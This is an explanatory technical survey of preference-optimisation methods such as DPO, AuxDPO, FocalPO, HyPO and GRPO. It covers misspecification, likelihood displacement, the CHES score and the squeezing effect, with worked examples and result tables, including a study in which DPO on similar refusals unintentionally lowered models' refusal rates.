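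IPO, the DPO variant mentioned earlier, has a stricter limit. Its loss is zero when $s$ has risen by exactly $1/(2\tau)$, where the developer sets the constant $\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is a rise of 5, so on a pair with $c=10$ a model trained to zero loss ends at $s=-5$, and the rejected answer is still about 150 times more probable.

### Reversed preferences at the optimum

The models in these experiments did not reach the lowest possible training loss. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) argues that a model can reverse people's preferences even when it reaches that minimum exactly with unlimited data.

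The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-answer pairs, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Each setting of the parameters produces one set of implicit rewards, and people's true rewards may not match any of these sets, in which case statisticians call the model misspecified.

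Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the implicit rewards whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by summing the KL divergences for each pair of answers, weighted by how many times the dataset compares that pair. If the model can represent the true rewards, these counts don't affect the optimum. Otherwise, they can determine which answer the model favours.

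Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta=0$ the answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1.0. Raising $\theta$ makes A more probable and B less probable, and no change in $\theta$ raises both relative to C.

Suppose the dataset compares A with B five times, B with C five times, and A with C fifty times. With $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest where

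$$50\,[\sigma(1)-\sigma(\theta)]+10\,[\sigma(-1)-\sigma(2\theta)]-5\,[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-\theta)]=0.$$

Each bracket is the true share of raters who prefer the first answer in a pair, minus the share the model predicts. The factors in front combine the number of comparisons with how strongly $\theta$ affects that pair. The fifty comparisons in which A usually beats C dominate the sum and raise $\theta$ to about 0.40. The model then fits those comparisons better but underrates B, the best answer.

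| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Method | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.199 |

With unbalanced counts, DPO leaves the model worse than it was before training, even though none of the labels are biased. The target itself is wrong, because the model is worse even at the lowest loss it can reach. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this problem because it optimises the average reward of the answers the policy actually gives. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that when the policy is limited but the reward model isn't, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO may not, even if it trains on fresh answers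 from the current model.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the training data. A penalty limits the offsets to combinations that, at least near the reference model, would not change which policy RLHF chooses. The offsets can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent.

It is unclear how much this theory explains about large language models. Its guarantees hold when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, but developers often use a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, ranking accuracy on the training pairs rose with enough training. The models could therefore represent many of the corrected rankings, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason those rankings were wrong when validation loss was lowest.

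AuxDPO improved test results when Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on some of the MMLU-Pro questions and tested it on the rest, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. On most of the graphics processors, the software reserved about 81 GiB of memory with AuxDPO and 26 GiB with DPO. The gains don't prove that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores, because AuxDPO's adjustable offsets might help in other ways, such as by reducing the influence of mislabelled pairs.

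### Two opposite ways to weight the pairs

If DPO rarely corrects the pairs it ranks wrongly, developers could either stop trying to correct them or try harder. Researchers have tested both approaches, and both did better than standard DPO.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the first option. Let $p$ be the probability that $y_w$ is preferred, as DPO predicts it from the margin. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log p$, and FocalPO multiplies it by $p^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma=0.05$. The change is mild. A pair with $p=0.1$, which training has fitted poorly so far, gets a gradient weight of 0.71, compared with 0.90 under DPO. Pairs with a high $p$ keep almost the same weight as under DPO.

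Liu and colleagues measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 48.2% with DPO and 54.7% with FocalPO, while a Mistral 7B model scored 20.6% and 22.5%. SimPO, an earlier method that uses no reference model, reached 53.7% on the Llama model and 21.5% on the Mistral model.

They also tested the reverse, a factor of $1-p$ that emphasises the pairs with low $p$, and it did worse than DPO. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the $1-p$ factor is much stronger than FocalPO's. At the start of training, when $p$ is one half on every pair, it halves the loss, while FocalPO's factor reduces it by about 3%.

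Yuan and colleagues took the second option with a method called HyPO. When the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer, HyPO treats the reference model as neutral, which amounts to setting $c$ to zero in the loss. A pair with $c=10$ then starts at a loss of 1.313 instead of 0.693. The loss for such pairs reaches 0.693 only when the two answers are equally probable, so a loss below 0.693 means the ranking is correct.

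In a direct comparison on a Llama 3 8B model, HyPO raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and a judge preferred its answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also retested FocalPO alongside both methods. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Starting model | DPO | FocalPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned base | 22.6% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
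| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | 24.3% | 27.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 45.1% | 49.5% |

HyPO's lead in this table overstates the effect of changing $c$, because the full method also uses a better reference model, already trained with SimPO, and adds an extra margin requirement to every pair. Averaged over the two Llama models and over win rates with and without the length correction, full HyPO beats DPO by 8.9 points. Without the two additions, the lead is 4.7 points.

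Opposite choices can both help because the two methods define a wrong pair differently. FocalPO uses the implicit rewards, which show whether the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one since training began, while HyPO uses the reference model's own ranking. The earlier pair with $c=10$, on which training has reached $s=-2$, is already right under FocalPO's definition, so it keeps nearly all of its weight. Under HyPO's definition it is still wrong and needs more weight. FocalPO's success is therefore weak evidence for giving less weight to the pairs that Chen and colleagues studied, even though Liu and colleagues cite that study as their motivation.

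A better reference model would also help, but only to a degree. When Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B as reference models on UltraFeedback, even the strongest gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of training pairs.

### Should training correct these rankings?

Correcting a ranking is only useful if the label is right. When a reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, the rater may have made a mistake, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could amplify such errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead reduces the weight of pairs whose labels look reversed. In a simulation where only clear-cut comparisons had reversed labels, the method flagged 95% of the reversed pairs and 0.8% of the others. Real raters also disagree about close calls, where errors are presumably much harder to detect.

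Most difficult pairs are probably not mistakes, however. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that reversing the labels of the 40% of examples with the highest validation loss brought only marginal gains, and concludes that difficult examples are not necessarily errors. Yet training on a selected half of the data, without the pairs too difficult for the model, beat the standard methods on three benchmarks. Larger models benefited from more difficult pairs, so whether a pair is worth correcting may depend on the model as much as on the label.

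Length also affects the ranking. Chen and colleagues observed that the pairs with the largest $c$ are substantially longer than the easy ones. Suppose a user asks how tides work, the preferred answer is a good 200-token explanation, and the rejected answer is "I don't know." If the explanation's tokens have an average log-probability of −1, the whole text has a log-probability of −200. A model that replies "I don't know" only once in a million attempts gives that reply a log-probability of about −14. The rejected answer is therefore far more probable than the preferred one, but almost every user still gets an explanation, because there are countless good ways to word one. To correct the ranking, training would have to make the model memorise this exact explanation or make the short reply almost impossible.

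*Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects more generally that ranking accuracy on recorded pairs ignores how likely the model is to produce either answer. The objection is convincing for pairs of very different lengths and for answers the model would hardly ever write. It is weaker when the two answers are about equally long and the model often gives the rejected one, since correcting the ranking would then change what users read. None of the experiments above separates these cases, so the share of uncorrected pairs that matter is unknown.

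In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) list the difficulty of correcting rankings among DPO's known weaknesses, but they consider its failure to make preferred answers more probable the most significant.

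## Why can a preferred answer become less likely during training?

Because DPO's loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability from −40 to −45, which makes it about 150 times less likely, and lowers the rejected answer's from −42 to −60. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair still falls from 0.693 to 0.241, and the ranking is correct both before and after.

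Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for when a preferred answer becomes less likely during training. They measured it by comparing the preferred answers' average log-probability before and after training.

Displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability during training, is called benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Suppose developers want a model to decline a dangerous request. It is harmless for "I can't help with that" to lose probability to "Sorry, I can't assist", but if it loses probability to the dangerous instructions, training has made the model more likely to provide them.

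The loss doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible answers, where one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest for any policy that also gives them equal probability, including one that gives almost all its probability to the third answer, which neither rater saw.

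### How one training step can lower both answers

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which to move the model's parameters to raise $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ fastest. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{preferred: }\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle,\qquad \text{rejected: }\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2.$$

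The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. It is large when two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step can't shrink the margin. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$.

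For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_w=(1,1)$ and $g_l=(3,1)$. The inner product is 4, $\|g_w\|^2=2$ and $\|g_l\|^2=10$. The preferred answer's log-probability therefore changes by $2-4=-2$, and the rejected answer's by $4-10=-6$. The margin grows by 4 although both answers become less probable.

Real preference pairs often have overlapping gradients. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive inner product for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. In those pairs, making the rejected answer less likely also pushes down the preferred answer's probability, though that probability only falls overall if the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. The overlap is unsurprising, because some pairs are nearly identical. In one pair, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and they differ only in whether they call him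 the protagonist.

### Experiments with one-word answers

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training with many examples at once, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it could happen without the first two causes by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, using models of up to eight billion parameters. Each prompt asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 such prompts, using the preferred tokens as labels, then ran 100 DPO steps on one prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

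The table shows the averages over the remaining runs. The last column compares step 100 with the start of DPO. A dash means the preferred token was not among the three largest gainers in most runs.

| Model | Preferred token over rejected token | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Net change by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | – |
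| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

Llama's probability of "Yes" had the largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless. A language model treats "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front as separate tokens. By step 100, the two lower-case forms had together gained 0.95 in probability, so the model still agreed with the statement but wrote the word in a different form.

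Each fall in the third column is the largest drop between any two steps of training, so it may start from a peak that DPO itself produced. For example, Llama's "Yes" gained 0.53 in the first five steps, so its average probability before training was at most 0.47. In four of the six cases, the preferred token ended up more probable than it was before DPO. Those cases don't meet the formal definition of displacement, which compares the model before and after training.

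More worryingly, training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" initially made "Yes" more likely. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three largest gainers in all eight remaining runs, so a developer who stopped there would have had a model that was much more likely to give the opposite answer. By step 25, a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and no form of "yes" was among the largest gainers. A researcher who tested only the final model would have missed the earlier rise in "Yes". The effect was rarer in Gemma, where a form of "yes" was among the largest gainers in at most three of ten runs.

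### Why the opposite answer can gain

At each point in an answer, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, its unembedding $W_z$. The inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ is the token's score, and the model converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities.

To favour $y_w$ over $y_l$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Any other token $z$ then gains or loses score according to

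$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

If the two answers have similar meanings, the subtraction can remove much of what they share. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the difference between them may point away from negation.

An invented example with two coordinates shows the effect. Let the first coordinate represent how negative a word is and the second how ordinary it is. Let "No" be $(2,1)$, "Never" $(3,-1)$ and "Yes" $(-2,1)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-1,2)$. Moving $h$ by half of this difference changes the scores as follows:

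| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Never (rejected) | −2.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The preference loss has fallen because "No" has gone from three times to about 37 times as probable as "Never", even though the model now usually says "Yes".

Training also changes the unembeddings, which favours the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, training on a single pair of one-token answers can never lower the preferred token's probability. They argue from this that the "squeezing effect", in which lowering one token's probability mainly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, can't explain displacement by itself.

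### The CHES score

With longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues combine them into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

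The first term measures how much the two answers overlap inside the model, and a larger overlap lowers the preferred answer's probability more. The second term measures the preferred answer's overlap with itself, which raises that probability. A high score therefore predicts displacement. The formula resembles the condition on gradients above but takes much less compute, because it needs only one pass of the data through the model and no training.

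The CHES score is an approximation. The exact expression for longer answers has a separate coefficient for each pair of positions and a separate contribution from the unembeddings. The score omits that contribution and sets all the coefficients to one. Razin and colleagues justify setting them to one by observing that over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

Suppose the preferred answer has two tokens with hidden embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Then $H_w=(2,1)$ and $\|H_w\|^2=5$. The scores for three possible rejected answers are:

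| Rejected answer | $H_l$ | $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle$ | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, two tokens | (3, 2) | 8 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Different, two tokens | (−1, 2) | 0 | −5 | −1.25 |
| Similar, four tokens | (6, 4) | 16 | 11 | 0.75 |

The third answer gets a higher raw score than the first only because it is longer. The length-normalised score corrects this by dividing the first term by the product of the two answers' lengths and the second term by the square of the preferred answer's length.

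To test the raw CHES score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it, took groups of 512 pairs at five points from lowest to highest, and trained a separate model on each group. The preferred answers' average log-probability rose with the lowest-scoring group, and it rose less or fell more as the group's score increased. Two other similarity measures, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the overlap between the final hidden embeddings alone, did not predict the fall.

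Length may explain part of this success. The rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, while the preferred answer was often longer in low-scoring pairs. A longer preferred answer has more tokens whose log-probabilities can rise, so its total log-probability can rise further.

### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in the realistic task of training chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They used 435 prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and kept 15% for testing. For each prompt, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each wrote two answers. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them.

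The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on the test prompts. For example, Gemma had twice declined to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency before training, but listed the steps afterwards.

The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

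Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. One adds a supervised term to the loss, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which always pushes the preferred answer up. Another replaces the models' own answers with "gold" pairs, in which humans had labelled one answer from another model as a refusal and one as compliance. The last keeps only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. The preferred answers' average log-probability changed as follows:

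| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering increased refusals more than the supervised term did. After filtering, the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability, but most of it must have gone to other refusals, so the displacement was now benign. A researcher who judged the runs by the preferred answers' log-probability would have chosen the supervised term over filtering and ended up with a model that refused less often.

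The size of these effects may not generalise. For the original pairs, Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss after one pass through the data, and a smaller one might have done less damage. Filtering worked only when they kept no more than 15% of the pairs. They did not test whether filtering helps in ordinary instruction-following, where they think displacement may often be benign.

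Displacement is riskier in mathematics because few answers are correct, so almost any other answer that gains probability is wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning.

### Should researchers expect preferred answers to become less likely?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that some fall is a normal consequence of training. Take answers sampled from the reference model and average their changes in log-probability. By the definition of KL divergence,

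$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Any change to the policy from the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of answers sampled from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The first answer's log-probability rises by 0.47 and the second's falls by 0.92, so the average change is −0.22, even if the first answer is much better.

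The same argument applies to preferred answers if they resemble samples from the reference model. Developers often create this resemblance on purpose by fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO. The model then already fits those answers closely, so moving away from that fit makes them less probable on average.

When Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts with this fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. When they trained it without the fine-tuning, the preferred summaries' implicit rewards stayed above zero. In a later study of overoptimisation, they found that win rates at first improved as the preferred answers became less probable but declined after a certain point, so a moderate fall in probability can accompany better answers.

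Razin and colleagues reply that displacement doesn't require prior fine-tuning, because they also saw it in base models. Without the fine-tuning step, Llama's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10, but this is again the largest drop between any two steps. For five of the six model and token combinations, the preferred token had gained probability by step 100 in every run. In the sixth, Llama with "Yes" over "No", it had gained probability in at least five of seven runs. These results show that the preferred token's probability can fall temporarily without prior fine-tuning, but they don't contradict the claim about the net change.

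The equation also helps explain the refusal experiment, though neither team makes this point. Both answers in every pair came from the model before DPO, so their average log-probability should fall as training moves the policy away from that model. The preferred answers alone could still have become more likely, but most of them were refusals that differed little from the rejected answers.

Rafailov and colleagues explain why preferred answers become less likely on average, while Razin and colleagues show that the lost probability can go to harmful answers. Both are right, because they address different questions. The equation has the same form whether a summariser is improving or a chat model is losing its refusals. Rafailov and colleagues also warn in *From r to Q* that DPO lowers the probability of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses".

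This argument doesn't apply when the preferred answers are unlike anything the reference model would write, for example because a stronger model wrote them. Such answers have plenty of room to become more probable, as they did with the gold pairs, so a large fall in their probability is a better reason to suspect a problem.

### What to record besides the margin

The training chart should show the changes in the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, $\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ and $\Delta_\theta(y_l)$, as separate lines for both training and held-out pairs. Yang and colleagues found that both kinds of answer also became less probable on average on UltraFeedback's test set, so displacement is not just a side effect of memorising the training pairs.

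A third line, showing the average for answers freshly sampled from the reference model, would estimate the fall that the KL equation predicts. If the preferred answers resemble those samples and fall by about the same amount per token, the general movement of the policy is enough to explain the fall. If they fall much further, training is making the preferred answers in particular less likely.

An answer's total probability can also hide which part of the answer changed. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. A large fall in the total may therefore come from one unusual word or from the token that turns a refusal into compliance, and telling these apart requires per-token values.

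Measuring only at the start and end of training can miss temporary changes, such as the brief rise of "Yes" in OLMo. The timing also varies between tasks. In *ACPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that handle images and text, the preferred answer's implicit reward rises at first and then falls markedly after step 1,000.

These probabilities don't show whether the answers that became more likely are acceptable. To find out, researchers need to sample answers from the current model at each checkpoint and classify them by the behaviour they care about. The test set can be small. In the refusal experiment, about 65 prompts were enough to show the drop in refusals.

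## What does training against rejected answers do to all the others?

When both recorded answers lose probability, some other answers must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how one training step on one answer changes the probability of every other answer. They found that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can also lower nearly all the others, while raising the one the model already favoured.

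### How one update affects other answers

Suppose training takes one small step on an example $x_u$ with target token $y_u$. The log-probabilities of all tokens on another example $x_o$ then change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;A(x_o)\;K(x_o,x_u)\;G(x_u,y_u),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The last term, $G$, is the direction set by the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the model's current probabilities minus a list with a one for the target token and zeros elsewhere. If four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 and the second is the target, then $G=(0.70,-0.80,0.09,0.01)$. Because $G$ has a minus sign in front, training raises the second token's score and lowers the other three.

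$K$ measures how similar the two examples are inside the model by comparing the gradients of their token scores. It is large when parameter changes that affect one example also affect the other. $A$ converts changes in score into changes in log-probability, and it depends on the current prediction for $x_o$. It subtracts the average score change because raising every score equally would not change the probabilities.

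A classifier of handwritten digits shows the effect of $K$. Training it on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike. Its predictions for digits that look unlike a 4 hardly change.

For DPO, $G$ has one part for the preferred answer and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected answer. Both are multiplied by the weight described earlier, which shrinks as the margin grows.

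The formula covers a single step. To explain a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. In the digit classifier, they could compute $K$ directly. Its size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most influenced which others stayed roughly the same. Computing $K$ for a language model takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size instead. The bound was fairly stable, but this is weaker evidence because the true value can change while the bound does not.

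### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland analyse a simplified model that predicts one token and updates only its output layer. A step that pushes token $y$ down reverses the supervised update, so the scores $z$ become

$$z_i'=z_i+p_i\quad(i\ne y),\qquad z_y'=z_y+p_y-1$$

for a step of size one. Every other token's score rises by its own current probability $p_i$, so the most probable token gets the largest increase. To find the new probabilities, multiply each old one by $e$ raised to its score change, then divide by the total.

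| Token | Before | Score change when training pushes D down | After | Score change when training pushes A down | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 | −0.30 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 | +0.20 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 | +0.09 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | +0.01 | 0.012 |

When training pushes down D, A's probability rises by 0.103. Only 0.008 of that comes from D, which already had a low probability. In what is called the squeezing effect, the other 0.095 comes from B and C, which the update did not target. When training pushes down A instead, B, C and D all become more likely.

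For a very small step, the same equations give a simple rule. A token $i$ other than $y$ gains probability only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y.$$

The sum of squares here is 0.538. When D is the rejected token, the threshold is 0.528. Only A exceeds it, so only A gains. When A is the rejected token, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. The threshold is highest when the model is very confident and the rejected token is very unlikely. If all tokens are equally probable, the threshold is zero and all the other tokens gain equally.

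This helps explain why off-policy pairs can do more damage. Another model or a person wrote the rejected answer, so it often contains tokens that the policy would rarely choose, like D, whereas an answer the policy wrote itself consists mostly of likely tokens, like A. On-policy training that penalises only sampled tokens also penalises unlikely ones less often. It penalises D about once in a hundred draws, while a fixed dataset can apply the full push every time a pair with D in its rejected answer comes up.

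On-policy answers do not guarantee safety, though. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the models had written both answers in each pair, and their refusal rates still dropped sharply. The similarity between the two answers better explains that drop.

Squeezing also weakens when the loss pushes one token up and another down in the same context. The two updates then cancel for every token except the preferred and rejected ones, whose scores change by +1 and −1. If B is preferred and D is rejected, B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.407 instead of falling to 0.139. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' proof that output-layer updates alone can't lower the probability of a preferred one-token answer. In longer answers, the contexts differ after the first word on which the two answers disagree, so the updates cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates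 when the contexts are dissimilar, but leave a detailed analysis of the interaction to future work.

### Tracking many kinds of answer

To test these predictions, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of answer, including the two recorded answers, paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions and scrambled words.

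During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred answers became steadily more probable. Paraphrases and rejected answers became slightly more probable at first, because they resembled the training text, then less probable. Scrambled words lost probability from the start. More surprisingly, preferred answers to *other* training questions kept gaining probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain one type of hallucination, where a model answers a question with material it learned for a different one.

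DPO eventually lowered the probability of every tracked answer. Rejected answers became less likely faster than their paraphrases did, and preferred answers more slowly than theirs, as the similarity term predicts. But similarity alone doesn't explain why the probability of unrelated answers fell so fast.

The missing probability went to the model's top choices. The researchers summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer, and this sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. Supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves only from −130 to −90. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF, where log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred answers and 26.35 for rejected answers, but rose by 5.85 for the top choices.

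The top tokens may not form a sensible answer, because the model chooses each one after reading the preferred answer up to that point, not its own earlier choices. The rise shows that the model became more confident at each step, which may make repetitive text more common, but it doesn't identify an answer that users would see. It does give some evidence about where probability goes, whereas the KL argument by Rafailov and colleagues predicts only that typical answers lose it.

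If unlikely rejected answers cause the damage, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred *and* the rejected answers, then ran DPO as usual. Two AI judges compared its answers to 1,000 HH-RLHF test questions with those of a model that had followed the standard procedure. The table shows how often the judges chose the new method:

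| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected answers, but better afterwards. Other answers also lost probability more slowly. The judges disagree considerably about the size of the gain. Reduced squeezing may not explain all of the gain, because the new method also used twice as many fine-tuning examples.

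### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to one question, and each gets a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $q$ of the answers is correct, the resulting advantages are

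$$\text{correct: }\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad\text{wrong: }-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With six correct answers out of eight, each correct one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training raises the probability of every token in a correct answer and lowers it for every token in a wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the group provides no training signal.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that correct answers sometimes gain very little probability, or even lose some, when a model is also trained against wrong answers. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. To measure it, they applied a single GRPO update to small Qwen and DeepSeek models for one question, recorded the change in the correct answers' log-probability, and reset the model before the next question. When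 they removed the penalty on wrong answers, the gains were several times larger for many of the affected questions.

The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question, for example, was how many odd primes are below 30. The correct answer lists nine, while a wrong answer follows the same steps but leaves out 29 and counts eight. GRPO penalises every token in the wrong answer, including the valid steps it shares with the correct one.

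Removing the penalty altogether is not the solution. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% when it learned only from correct answers. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on selected tokens, using a measure of embedding similarity related to the CHES score. They call the method NTHR, and it raised the average scores as follows:

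| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

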